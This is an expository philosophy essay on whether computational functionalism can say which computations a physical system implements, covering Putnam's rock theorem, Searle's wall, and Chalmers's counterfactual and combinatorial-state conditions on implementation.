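# Can computational functionalism say which computations a physical system performs?

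## Why computational functionalism needs a rule of implementation

Computational functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that performing the right computation is sufficient for having a given conscious experience, whatever the system is made of. A system has experience, or phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as standard cases in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, which classifies objections to computational functionalism. The position goes back to Hilary Putnam's papers from the 1960s. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) calls it mainstream, though certainly not the consensus, and states a stronger form in which the right computations are both necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

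Stated this way, computational functionalism leaves out how computations relate to physical systems. Mathematicians define computations abstractly, in terms of states, symbols, and rules for passing from one state to the next, whereas brains and computers are physical. Before we can ask whether a physical system has an experience because of its computation, we need to know what it takes for the system to perform one computation and not another. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a computation it actually performs *implementation*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, described it as the bridge between the theory of computation and the theory of physical systems. Campero and colleagues admit that "computational organisation" has no precise definition yet, and roughly define it as physical processes that handle information in systematic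 ways. That is precise enough for most engineering, but not for a theory on which a system's computations determine whether it is in pain.

### What the view claims, and what it leaves open

Computational functionalism is one kind of functionalism, the view that a mental state is identified by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with the system's other states. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the heart. Anything that pumps blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalism adds that the roles that matter for the mind are computational, a claim other functionalists can reject. On a biological version of functionalism, which the paper associates with Ruth Millikan, the role of pain includes its effects on hormones and on the body's regulation of itself,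 which involve more than processing data.

The addition creates the need for a rule. Pumping blood is a physical process that a flow meter can detect, but no meter detects the computing of a square root. An observer measures voltages or firing rates and then has to say what computation they amount to.

The term "computation" also needs a narrower definition. Two programs can sort the same list by different steps, one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items (bubble sort) and the other by merging lists that are already in order (merge sort). Chandaria and colleagues place computational functionalism at the level of the algorithm, where these programs differ, and Campero and colleagues attribute the same reading to Chalmers, among others. A rule of implementation therefore has to determine which internal steps a system takes as well as what it outputs.

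Computational functionalism differs from the claim that a computer could simulate a brain, though people often confuse the two. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer) can compute any function that some step-by-step procedure can compute. That thesis is only about functions, so we need a much stronger physical thesis to conclude that a computer could simulate a brain. According to this stronger thesis, a Turing machine can simulate how any physical system changes over time, as accurately as one likes. Even this implies nothing about what the brain itself computes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, a program may model rocks and rivers well, but they need not be computing anything.

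Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can therefore accept that the brain can be simulated but deny that the simulation would feel anything. Conversely, a computational functionalist may hold, as Campero and colleagues note, that the relevant computation is analog, in which case no digital machine would be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues say that computational functionalism rests partly on the claim that the brain can be simulated. This seems too strong, because the claim that the right computation suffices for consciousness does not require this, though an argument for minds in silicon may.

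### A machine with two states

The easiest computation to work with is a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table giving the next state for each state and input. A push-button light switch, for example, has two states, off and on, and at each tick of a clock somebody either presses the button or leaves it alone.

| Present state | Next state if pressed | Next state if left alone |
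|---|---|---|
| off | on | off |
| on | off | on |

That table is the entire automaton. In symbols, it is a set of states X, a set of inputs I and a transition function δ: X × I → X. For example, δ(off, press) = on. This definition does not mention copper, springs or electricity. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) uses the same definition but adds a starting state and outputs.

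The switch on the wall has a plastic button, a latch and two metal contacts, and its exact physical state, down to the position of every atom, changes from one microsecond to the next. The natural way to explain how it implements a table with two states is to group all the physical states in which the contacts touch as "on" and all those with a gap as "off", and to observe that the switch, described this way, follows the table.

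A rule that assigns computational states to physical states is a *mapping*. On the simple mapping account, which began with Putnam and owes its name to Peter Godfrey-Smith, the existence of a suitable mapping is all there is to implementation. A physical system implements an automaton if and only if there is a function *f*, from groups of the system's physical states to states of the automaton, such that:

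> whenever the system goes from a state in group *p* to a state in group *q*, the automaton goes from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*).

If the automaton has inputs, a second function *g* must map physical events to those inputs (a finger pushing the button counts as "press"). For each physical event *u*, the condition then becomes δ(*f*(*p*), *g*(*u*)) = *f*(*q*).

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, physicists usually describe a system with continuously varying quantities, which give it uncountably many states, while a computational description has at most countably many. The mapping therefore has to group many physical states under one computational state or leave them out.

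*Coarse-graining* means grouping many detailed physical states into one larger state. Physicists do it when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore where each molecule is. Chip designers do it with voltages. In one common convention for 5-volt circuits, anything below about 1.5 volts counts as 0, anything above about 3.5 counts as 1, and the values in between count as neither. Wires at 4.1 and 4.7 volts are in different physical states but the same computational state.

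Anyone who adopts such a convention chooses both the boundaries between groups and the names of the groups. Swapping the names can change which function a gate computes. Campero and colleagues reproduce the example of a gate that outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts is called "1" and OR if 5 volts is called "0". The boundaries seem less optional. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, follow the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini in holding that the labels on digits are arbitrary but the grouping need not be, if it is fixed by how the mechanism processes physical states. For example, the next transistor responds the same way to 4.1 and 4.7 volts but differently to 0.3 volts, whatever those voltages are called.

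The simple mapping account does not restrict either decision. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. If we group T and T+2 as state 0, and T+1 and T+3 as state 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, just as the light switch goes off, on, off, on when somebody presses the button at every tick. Under this account, the rock implements an automaton that alternates between two states, because the condition covers only the transitions the rock actually goes through and the account does not require T and T+2 to have anything in common. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton in much this way.

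### Two kinds of independence from hardware

When people call computation "implementation-independent", they may mean that the same computation can run on different hardware. A light switch, a pair of transistors and a person turning a card over can all follow the two-state table. This is usually called multiple realisability, and it is a consequence of coarse-graining. As Chandaria and colleagues point out, grouping implementations by the algorithm they share means allowing one algorithm to have many implementations. They caution that finding several materials that can implement an algorithm is no evidence that every material can.

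Or people may mean that the rule for identifying the computation mentions no particular hardware. A rule can fail this condition even if the computation it identifies can run on different machines. Suppose an engineer's rule is to read anything above 3.5 volts in silicon as 1, read a spike in neurons as 1, and count everything else as performing no computation. Silicon and neurons can run the same computation under this rule, so the computation is portable, but the rule is not neutral because it mentions particular hardware.

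Computational functionalism needs portability, meaning that systems made of different materials can perform the same computation. Otherwise, the phrase "whatever the material" adds nothing. A rule of implementation that names no material does not guarantee portability. For example, if a rule required a match down to the behaviour of every molecule, only a brain would satisfy it.

Computational functionalism also needs the neutral rule. The engineer's list makes the material matter again, through which materials it includes and what it says about each. Someone who believes living cells are special could write a list with an entry only for neurons, call it a theory of implementation, and still agree that experience depends on computation. The functionalist has to explain why that list is wrong, and offering a different list doesn't explain it. Something common to the legitimate entries has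 to justify them, and that is the real rule.

A rule that is neutral about material can still use physical facts, such as causes, separate parts, or what a system would have done with another input, since these can be found in any material. Chalmers's conditions on implementation are of this sort. But neutrality makes the rule harder to formulate, because a functionalist can't exclude the warm rock simply for being a rock.

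### The argument in numbered steps

The challenge to computational functionalism then runs as follows.

1. Which experience a system has depends on which computation it performs.
2. Which computation it performs depends on a mapping from its physical states to computational states.
3. No physical fact singles out one mapping as the right one.
4. So there is no fact about which experience the system has.

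Anyone with a toothache will find the conclusion hard to believe, and critics of computational functionalism rely on that. If there is a fact about the toothache, one of the premises must be false, and the critics would prefer to reject premise 1.

The conclusion follows only if the rival mappings yield different computations and those computations go with different experiences. If every mapping that fits a given brain led to the same experience, having many mappings would not be a problem.

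The problem also depends on how one reads premise 2. On the simple mapping account, a system implements a computation whenever *some* mapping works. If Putnam is right, it is then a fact that the rock computes everything. If the right computation also suffices for experience, the rock has every experience that any such computation brings, all at once. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* presents the threat this way, combining Putnam's claim with Chalmers's thesis that the right kind of computational structure suffices for having a mind. If a system instead performs a computation only relative to a mapping that somebody adopts, the conclusion follows as written, and there is no fact about the experience until somebody picks a mapping.

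Some critics deny premise 1 and accept the rest. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that what a system computes depends on an observer's mapping and infers that computational structure alone cannot ground consciousness. It proposes the self-maintaining, metabolic organisation of living things as the basis instead. This abandons computational functionalism, and insofar as the case for doing so rests on this argument, it is only as strong as premises 2 and 3.

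In *Computational Implementation* (2016), Michael Rescorla comes close to denying premise 2. He says that a computational model describes a system that reliably conforms to a finite set of mechanical instructions, and he declines to reduce implementation to a mapping or anything else more basic. Every theory has to take some notion as basic, but anyone who wants to know whether a particular brain conforms to particular instructions must say which of its physical states the instructions concern, and that looks a lot like choosing a mapping.

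Premise 3 is the most disputed. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel lists the constraints that philosophers have proposed for telling good mappings from bad ones: causal, counterfactual, mechanistic, representational, information-theoretic, and pragmatic constraints, and an appeal to natural groupings. He reports that none has clearly prevailed.

Ma and Kanai dispute the premise by separating interpretation from implementation. They concede that interpretation, such as reading a voltage as "1" or a neural response as "red", is up to the observer. But they take implementation to be a fact about how a system's states affect one another when somebody intervenes on them. A scientist still has to choose the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider. Unlike a label, this choice can be wrong, because experiments may fail to find the effects it implies. Ma and Kanai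 argue that once the scientist has chosen, the system's own dynamics determine the right level of detail. The rock's group of T and T+2 plainly fails a requirement they add in their companion paper, which is that each group of physical states must make a real difference to how the system behaves and responds to disturbance.

This deals with the rock, but it is less clear whether it defeats premise 3, since ruling out bad mappings is easier than singling out one correct mapping. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria of this kind can select different levels of detail in the same system. If two mappings survive and correspond to different experiences, the same argument applies to those two.

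Curtis-Trudel's own reply accepts that there are many mappings but denies that this is a problem. He borrows an example from Gottlob Frege. The number of a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs, but nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the person asking has cards or packs in mind. Similarly, he argues, once we fix a way of labelling a system's states, claims about what it computes are substantive. This may well be enough for computer science, which is what Curtis-Trudel is defending. It is harder to see how it helps with experience, because a toothache hurts whether or not anyone has chosen a labelling.

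## How an unrestricted mapping lets a rock run any program

In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam stated as a theorem that every ordinary open system realises (implements) every abstract finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach, so rocks, chairs and brains all qualify. Putnam was arguing partly against his own earlier functionalism, which he had come to reject. Unlike the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a warming rock, his proof doesn't rely on a rising temperature or a similarly convenient property.

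### The proof

A rock's *maximal state* is its complete physical state at an instant. Putnam assumes that an ordinary open system is in a different maximal state at every moment, and calls this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. He argues that no such system is shielded from natural clocks, whose electromagnetic and gravitational signals affect it slightly differently from one moment to the next. He also assumes a Principle of Continuity, that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous except perhaps at a finite or countably infinite set of points. He says both principles hold in classical physics, provided that only particles produce fields and there are at most countably many particles.

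Chalmers accepts the principle about non-repetition, but adds that signals from several sources might cancel out and leave a system that repeats itself. The simple mapping account would still have a problem, because a theorem about all non-repeating systems would apply to far too many systems.

The proof is easiest to follow for an automaton without inputs, whose table lists a single next state for each state. Putnam's example alternates between two states, A and B. To show that a rock implements it between 12:00 and 12:07, he proceeds like this:

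1. Write out what the automaton does in seven steps, starting from A. The result is A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
2. Cut the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the collection of all the maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let s2 be the collection for the next minute, and so on up to s7.
3. Define a physical state *a* as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state *b* as "s2 or s4 or s6". Philosophers call states defined with "or" *disjunctive*.
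4. Map *a* to A and *b* to B.

The rock is then in *a* for the first minute, *b* for the second, and so on, as the automaton requires. The same seven collections work equally well for other automata, such as the one in the last column of this table, which runs through the colours of a traffic light.

| Time | Rock's physical state | Two-state automaton | Traffic-light automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
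| 12:00–12:01 | s1 | A | green |
| 12:01–12:02 | s2 | B | amber |
| 12:02–12:03 | s3 | A | red |
| 12:03–12:04 | s4 | B | green |
| 12:04–12:05 | s5 | A | amber |
| 12:05–12:06 | s6 | B | red |
| 12:06–12:07 | s7 | A | green |

For the traffic light, "green" stands for "s1 or s4 or s7", "amber" for "s2 or s5" and "red" for "s3 or s6". The rock does the same thing in both columns. If a computation has a million steps, we divide the seven minutes into a million pieces. The rock has enough states for this because it passes through infinitely many in any interval.

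The mapping is consistent as long as the rock's maximal states never repeat. If the state at 12:00:30 recurred at 12:01:30, it would belong to both s1 and s2, so the mapping would have to assign it to both A and B.

Putnam's state *a* is a fixed collection of maximal states. The clock times only pick out its members, just as "everyone who was in the room at noon" picks out a fixed group of people. Some people object that Putnam's states change over time, but Chalmers calls this a misreading.

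The collection is odd, but it fits Putnam's general outlook. In the last chapter of *Representation and Reality*, he asks whether his nose and a lamp together make up an object, and answers that this is a matter of convention. Given that view of objects, he has little reason to be strict about what counts as a state.

So far, the proof establishes only that *b* follows *a* and *a* follows *b* during these seven minutes. Putnam also wanted to show that being in *a* *causes* the rock to go into *b*. He imagines a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* at a certain moment and knows the conditions at its boundary. The boundary is never in the same state twice either, so by the Principle of Continuity the being can work out which maximal state the rock is in. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, it can then calculate what the rock does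 next, including that it goes into *b*. Chalmers objects that the being should not be given the information about later times. His objection matters for accounts of implementation that require causation, but the simple mapping account requires only that the states follow one another in the right order, which the proof has already established.

Curtis-Trudel gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. It uses Push-Through, a technique from model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures make a formal description true. If two collections have equally many members, we can pair the members off and copy any structure from one collection to the other. So we group the rock's states into as many groups as the automaton has states, pair them off with a function *f*, and define transitions between the groups by copying the automaton's table:

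> T_rock(*s*) = *s*′ exactly when T_automaton(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*′).

This requires only that the rock have enough states, which seems too little. We have copied a pattern of transitions onto the rock's states, but the rock need not go through those states in that order. Putnam avoids this problem by defining his groups of states from what the rock actually does, minute by minute, so his mapping covers only those minutes.

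### Systems that respond to their surroundings

Putnam's theorem covers automata without inputs, which can't respond to the world as a mind does. He accepted that it does not carry over in full to automata with inputs and outputs. We can call the rock's internal states whatever we like, but our purposes usually limit what counts as an input or an output, and a rock doesn't respond to questions. He therefore argued only that a system with the right inputs and outputs implements *every* automaton with that pattern of inputs and outputs.

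Chalmers uses two machines to show how strong this claim still is. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other calculates at length whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way, so the two behave identically. If Putnam is right, the first machine also implements the second machine's computation, because we can group its internal states into disjunctions that follow the steps of the prime test.

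Computational functionalists hold that a mind depends on inner steps, whereas behaviourists hold that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. If any system with a given behaviour also counts as performing every set of inner steps that could produce it, this difference disappears. Putnam concluded that functionalism, if it were correct, "would imply behaviorism". Two people who behaved alike would then have to feel alike, whatever was going on inside them.

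### Searle's wall

John Searle made a similar claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), in a passage quoted in Scheutz's *Do Walls Compute After All?* (1998). He thought the standard definition of computation implies that every object is a digital computer under some description, and that for any program, any sufficiently complex object has a description under which it is running that program. His example was the wall behind his back, which he said was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that the brain runs. He used the example to argue more broadly that physical facts alone do not give a system any syntax.

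Putnam's theorem applies to every ordinary open system, however simple, but it covers only finite automata, and in full only those without inputs. Searle requires a sufficiently complex object but sets no limit on the program. His example is a wall that runs WordStar, a word processor whose behavior depends on which keys someone presses. The wall would need something that counts as a keystroke, and Putnam did not claim universal implementation for programs that take input.

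Searle also gave no proof. He asserted that a suitable pattern exists. He understandably found this plausible because a wall contains an enormous number of molecules, but their number alone doesn't show that a mapping exists.

Jack Copeland, a philosopher and historian of computing, gave a proof in 1996 and called the result "Searle's Theorem". As Scheutz sets it out, for any entity with enough distinguishable parts and any specification of a machine and its algorithm, there is a way of labelling the entity's parts that makes the specification true of it. To map WordStar onto the wall, we first run WordStar on an ordinary computer and record the contents of each register (a small storage slot in the processor) at every step. We then choose a part of the wall to stand for each register. We label whatever that part is doing during the first interval with the register's contents at the first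 step, and do the same for each later interval and step until the record ends.

Copeland noticed that this resembles an objection the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that scientists can learn only about the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members can be given any structure, so on Russell's view scientists could discover little beyond how many things there are.

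Copeland rejected the conclusion that walls run WordStar. He objected that the ordinary computer had done all the computing, that the labels were made up afterwards, and that they applied only to the recorded stretch of time. He also objected on the basis of what the wall would have done in other circumstances. Scheutz answers that the objections about the labels and their short duration have force, at best, if "implements" means that the wall *could* run the program, not if it means that the wall is running it now. Experience seems to depend on what is going on now, so the short duration does little to help a functionalist, for whom even seven minutes of pain in a wall would be a problem.

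### How much each argument claims

The philosopher William Lycan published an older case in 1981 and credited it to Ian Hinckfuss. A pail of water stands in the sun, full of convection currents, breeding bacteria and even more frantic molecular activity. Hinckfuss suggested that, with so much going on, the water might by chance briefly run a human being's program, and a functionalist would have to say that the water was conscious during that time.

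Philosophers call these *triviality arguments* because they are meant to show that a given account of implementation makes implementing a computation trivial. They differ considerably in their conclusions and in how well supported those conclusions are. Chalmers thinks Putnam's own argument fails, but he built a stronger version of it for objects that contain something like a clock and something like a dial.

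| Argument | Which systems | Which computations | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinckfuss's pail | a pail of water, briefly | a human being's program | chance, given so much activity |
| Putnam's theorem | every ordinary open system | every finite automaton without inputs | a proof from two physical principles |
| Putnam's extension | every such system with the right inputs and outputs | every finite automaton with those inputs and outputs | a variation on the same proof |
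| Searle's wall | every sufficiently complex object | every program | the claim that a matching pattern exists |
| Chalmers's version | every system with a clock and a dial | every finite automaton without inputs | a proof that also covers steps the system never takes |

Hinckfuss's claim is the most modest, and functionalists may have no reason to reject it. If the water really did fall into the organisation of a working brain by a fluke, a functionalist could accept that it was briefly conscious, since functionalism doesn't require minds to arise in the usual way. The case is a problem for functionalism only if the water qualifies because we may match molecules to symbols however we please. But then no fluke is needed, and by Putnam's reasoning the water is running through the program's states all the time.

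These arguments refute the simple mapping account's claim that the existence of a mapping is *sufficient* for implementation, though a mapping may still be necessary. An account with further conditions may avoid this problem, but someone must defend each new condition and check whether a cleverer mapping can satisfy it.

The arguments refute computational functionalism only if we add the premise that rocks don't have minds like ours. Chalmers says that if Putnam's result is correct, we must either accept an extreme form of panpsychism, on which minds are everywhere, or give up the idea that running the right computation is enough for a mind.

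### Why experience is harder to protect than engineering

Universal implementation would be awkward for computer science too. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a robot crossing an obstacle course. Normally, if we know which path-finding algorithm the robot uses, we can predict its route. If it implements every such algorithm, we can't predict anything, and whichever route it takes, we can say afterwards that it was following an algorithm that leads there. We also lose explanations. A laptop may take time proportional to n² to sort n numbers because it uses selection sort, which repeatedly searches the remaining numbers for the smallest one. Merge sort would take time proportional to n log n. But if the laptop is running merge sort as well, the choice of algorithm can't explain why it is slow.

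Engineers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which physical states count as which computational states, as chip designers do with voltages. As Curtis-Trudel points out, Putnam's recipe provides no fixed labelling because it requires a new one for each automaton, one for a run of A, B, A and another for a run of A, B, A, B, A.

*A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) treats Putnam's theorem as a fundamental challenge to unconventional computing, the attempt to compute with things other than ordinary chips, such as chemical reactions. The article's main goal is an algorithm that identifies the automaton a physical system "naturally" implements.

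Usefulness is a demanding test, and Searle's wall fails it. Scheutz remarks that computer dealers would be selling walls if walls were computers in any useful sense. Nobody can use the wall to write a letter, because with Copeland's method we would first have to run WordStar on a real computer to find out which molecules stand for which words.

The functionalist can't apply this test of usefulness to experience. If the wall's mapping comes with a headache, the headache is felt even though the mapping is useless to everyone. The same is true of the rock, the pail and a shaken bag of popcorn, a later example from Michael Edward Johnson.

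The problem extends to brains. A patient's brain under general anaesthetic is an ordinary open system, so Putnam's construction applies to it. If a certain sequence of computational states suffices for toothache, some mapping assigns that sequence to the patient's brain, and the patient has a toothache during the operation. Likewise, a person tasting coffee is also running whatever computation suffices for tasting tea. A functionalist can't dismiss these extra experiences as irrelevant, as an engineer can with unwanted computations in a circuit, because they would matter to whoever was having them.

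### Living with every mapping

Another objection to Searle's argument is that its premises would imply that nothing computes anything. At 12:01 the rock in the table enters state B, but if we swap the two names, it enters state A instead. Searle treats a description as revealing which program an object is running, so that we can then say the object is running it without adding "under this description". By the same reasoning, we can say that the rock is in A and that it is in B. But an automaton is never in two of its states at once, so the rock is not running the automaton. We can relabel a laptop's voltages in the same way, so the laptop isn't running anything either.

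The proposed remedy is to state the mapping every time, as physicists state a frame of reference when they give a speed. For any speed below that of light, a parked car is moving at that speed in some frame, but nobody infers that it is moving at all those speeds regardless of frame. Similarly, the wall runs WordStar relative to one mapping and something else relative to another.

This seems a fair complaint about how Searle put his point, but it doesn't help a theory of experience much. The functionalist now has to say which mappings bring experience, and if all of them do, the theory again implies that the rock has a toothache.

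Some defenders of computational psychology accept all the mappings and drop the claim that anything running the right program has a mind. Without that claim, one can consistently hold that a bucket of water has no mind, that running a certain program is fundamental to how the human brain thinks, and that some mapping makes the bucket run the same program. These defenders point out that other sciences do without such rules. Geologists, for instance, have no tidy condition that suffices for a mass of rock to be a tectonic plate. On this view, a computational description of the brain is worth having because it predicts what people say and do and fits what neuroscientists find there. The bucket does nothing that needs a computational explanation, so admitting that some mapping fits it is harmless.

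This seems a good defence of computational psychology, because it explains why people studying language or planning can ignore the bucket example. But it gives up the sufficiency claim, and that means giving up computational functionalism. It also relies heavily on behaviour to pick out the systems that need explaining, and behaviour is a poor guide to whether a completely paralysed patient is in pain. And it treats having a mind as a matter of degree, which is easier to believe about planning than about pain. Anyone who wants to keep the sufficiency claim has to deny that the bucket runs the program, which requires a condition on implementation that Putnam's mappings fail to meet.

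## Requiring causes, counterfactuals and separate parts

Chalmers thinks the problem with Putnam's mappings is that the simple mapping account requires too little of the transitions between states. He doesn't rely on the more obvious objection that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is not a proper physical state. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he sees no objective line that could serve this purpose. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, adds that proper physical states are often disjunctive. For example, many different arrangements of moving molecules give a rock the same thermal energy.

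### What the system would have done

Chalmers requires that if the rock were in state *a*, it would go into state *b*, however it came to be in *a*. It isn't enough that *b* happened to follow *a*. This requirement is the *counterfactual condition*, and Chalmers calls an if-then statement of this kind a strong conditional. Campero and colleagues use multiplication as an example. A device that gives 9 for 3 × 3 on one occasion is multiplying only if it would also give the right answers for other numbers.

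Putnam's rock fails the condition in two ways. First, the transitions it actually goes through are unreliable. Putnam needs the rock to be open to outside influences because they keep its states from repeating, but if those influences had been slightly different at 12:01, the rock might have gone from *a* into a state that the mapping doesn't cover. Second, the rock has nothing corresponding to the transitions it never goes through. If the automaton's table includes C → D and the run only alternates between A and B, Putnam's recipe doesn't assign any physical state to C.

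Chalmers therefore strengthens the definition. The mapping must cover every state of the automaton, and:

> For every transition P → Q in the automaton's table, if the system were in a physical state that maps to P, this would cause it to enter a physical state that maps to Q.

By this standard, Putnam has shown only that the rock reproduces a *trace* of the automaton, the list of states the automaton goes through on one run. Chalmers compares a system that can do only this to a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life. Some critics of functionalism, including the cybernetics researcher Mark Bishop, argue from traces alone, because they doubt that what a system would have done in other circumstances can affect what it feels.

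Putnam had already replied to one counterfactual requirement, that if the rock had not been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*. On David Lewis's analysis, whether this is true depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours, and Putnam objected that "similar" is vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain. Chalmers answers that he requires *a* to lead to *b* in all situations, or perhaps most, much as the law of gravity applies to any two masses in any circumstances. His conditionals therefore don't depend on comparing worlds.

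The phrase "or perhaps most" allows for exceptions. A brain stops following its usual transitions if someone hits it hard enough, so a usable condition must exclude some disturbances, and Sprevak expects what counts as reliable to vary with context. This variation hardly matters for Putnam's rock, since his mapping guarantees nothing if even one photon arrives differently. It could matter for damaged or very noisy brains, where a theory of experience would need a threshold that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

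### A clock and a dial

Sprevak notes that in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993 and published in 2012, Chalmers credited the counterfactual requirements with doing "all the work" against triviality. By 1996, Chalmers had found a way around them.

His construction needs a clock and a dial. A *clock* is any part of the system that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, whatever happens around it. A *dial* is a part that can be put in any of many states and stays there. Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial. Sprevak says one can also just put a wristwatch inside the system.

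Suppose an automaton has the transitions A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. We write [3, 2] for the physical state in which the clock is at 3 and the dial is at 2. The dial is at 1 on the actual run, so we map [1, 1] to A and then follow the automaton's transitions as the clock advances. This never reaches C or D, so we also map [1, 2] to C and follow the transitions from there.

| Clock | Dial at 1 (the actual run) | Dial at 2 (never happens) |
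|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | B | B |

State A now corresponds to "[1, 1] or [3, 1] or [3, 2]", and we define the other states in the same way. Every strong conditional now holds. For example, if the dial had been at 2 when the clock was at 1, the system would have been in C, and it would then have gone into D because the clock advances while the dial does not move. An automaton with more unvisited states may need more dial positions, but the procedure is the same. The only remaining problem is that the clock's last state has no successor. Chalmers solves this by assuming that the clock never runs out of states, which he considers realistic for most continuous systems.

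So every system with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs, even under the stronger definition. Chalmers attributes this to the automata's simple structure. Without inputs, each state has exactly one successor, so each starting state leads through a fixed sequence of states into a loop. Sequences from different starting states may merge. A system with a clock and a dial already has this structure. A person's life may also follow a single path, but she would have acted differently if events had been different, and an automaton without inputs can't represent this.

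### A record of every input

When a computation takes inputs, a state can have several successors, as "off" does in the light switch's table. A clock and a dial can't reproduce this, because the clock advances in the same way whatever the input.

Relabelling the states of some other device may not help either. If the device ends up in the same physical state after two different histories, one that should leave the switch on and one that should leave it off, that state would need both labels. Chalmers saw that a device can avoid this problem by keeping a record of all its inputs, because it then never ends up in the same state after two different histories.

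He calls such a record an *input memory*. Imagine a notebook in which a device writes P at every tick when somebody presses the button and N at every tick when nobody does. We start from "off" and map each possible page of the notebook to the state the switch would be in after those inputs:

- the blank page, N, NN and PP map to off;
- P, PN and NP map to on;
- in general, a page maps to on if it contains an odd number of Ps, and to off otherwise.

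If PN is written on the page and somebody presses the button, the page will then read PNP, which maps to off, as the table requires. Every other combination of page and input also leads to the state the table requires, including combinations that never occur. If an automaton has states that no sequence of inputs can reach from the starting state, a dial supplies them as before.

The system must still produce the right outputs for every sequence of inputs, so a rock with an input memory does not implement a chess program. But any system with the right behaviour, an input memory and a dial implements *every* automaton with that behaviour. Adding an input memory and a dial to Chalmers's machine that always outputs zero makes it implement his prime tester too, although nothing in it tests for primes. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive", but accepts it as a result about finite-state automata.

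Putnam's charge that functionalism collapses into behaviourism therefore nearly holds, because two people disposed to behave in exactly the same way would have the same mental states as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. The construction may also apply to Ned Block's giant lookup table, a machine that stores a reply for every possible series of inputs and does no other processing. Chalmers is unsure about a finite table, because the conditionals fail when the entries run out, but he points out that a human life is also finite.

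He also gives a separate argument for the collapse, which doesn't require notebooks. By a standard theorem, any two finite-state automata with the same input–output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton with that behaviour. For the zero machine and the prime tester, the simplest such automaton has a single state and outputs zero. If a system implements two automata, each sufficient for its behaviour, and one of them implements the other, then the system's mental properties plausibly come from the simpler one, since the rest is detail about how the system carries it out. But then any two systems that behave alike have the same mental properties. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist must give up that principle or stop describing minds as finite-state automata.

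### States made of parts

Chalmers stops describing minds as finite-state automata. Each state of such an automaton is a single item with no internal structure, whereas the state of a brain consists of the states of billions of neurons that affect one another. He proposes the *combinatorial-state automaton*, whose state is a list of substates (x₁, …, xₙ). Each substate has finitely many possible values and its own rule of change, which may depend on the whole list and on the inputs u₁, …, uₖ:

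> xᵢ′ = δᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ, u₁, …, uₖ)

To implement this automaton, a physical system must have *n* separate parts, with a mapping *fᵢ* from the physical states of part *i* to the values of xᵢ, and a mapping *gⱼ* for each input. The condition is then:

> if the parts were in physical states p₁, …, pₙ and received physical inputs v₁, …, vₖ, this would cause each part *i* to go into a state pᵢ′ such that *fᵢ*(pᵢ′) = δᵢ(*f*₁(p₁), …, *fₙ*(pₙ), *g*₁(v₁), …, *gₖ*(vₖ)).

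Outputs have a similar condition. Chalmers stipulates that each part must occupy its own region of space.

A two-bit counter, for example, counts 0, 1, 2, 3 in binary and starts again. The low bit changes at every tick, and the high bit changes only if the low bit is 1.

| High bit, low bit | Next high bit | Next low bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

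Suppose a box contains two levers, the left one for the high bit and the right one for the low bit, with "up" for 1 and "down" for 0. The box implements the counter if eight conditionals are true of it, two for each row. One is that if the left lever were down and the right lever up, the left lever would go up at the next tick.

For *n* bits there are 2ⁿ combinations, each with *n* conditionals, so there are *n* × 2ⁿ conditionals in total. Each additional binary input doubles that total.

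| Bits | Combinations | Conditionals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 32 billion |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³² |

Chalmers allows a shorter list of conditionals when a substate depends on only a few others. The counter's low bit depends only on itself, so six conditionals are enough. If each of 100 bits depends on three bits, the list has 800 conditionals. The shorter list is just as demanding, though, because each conditional must hold whatever values the other 97 bits have.

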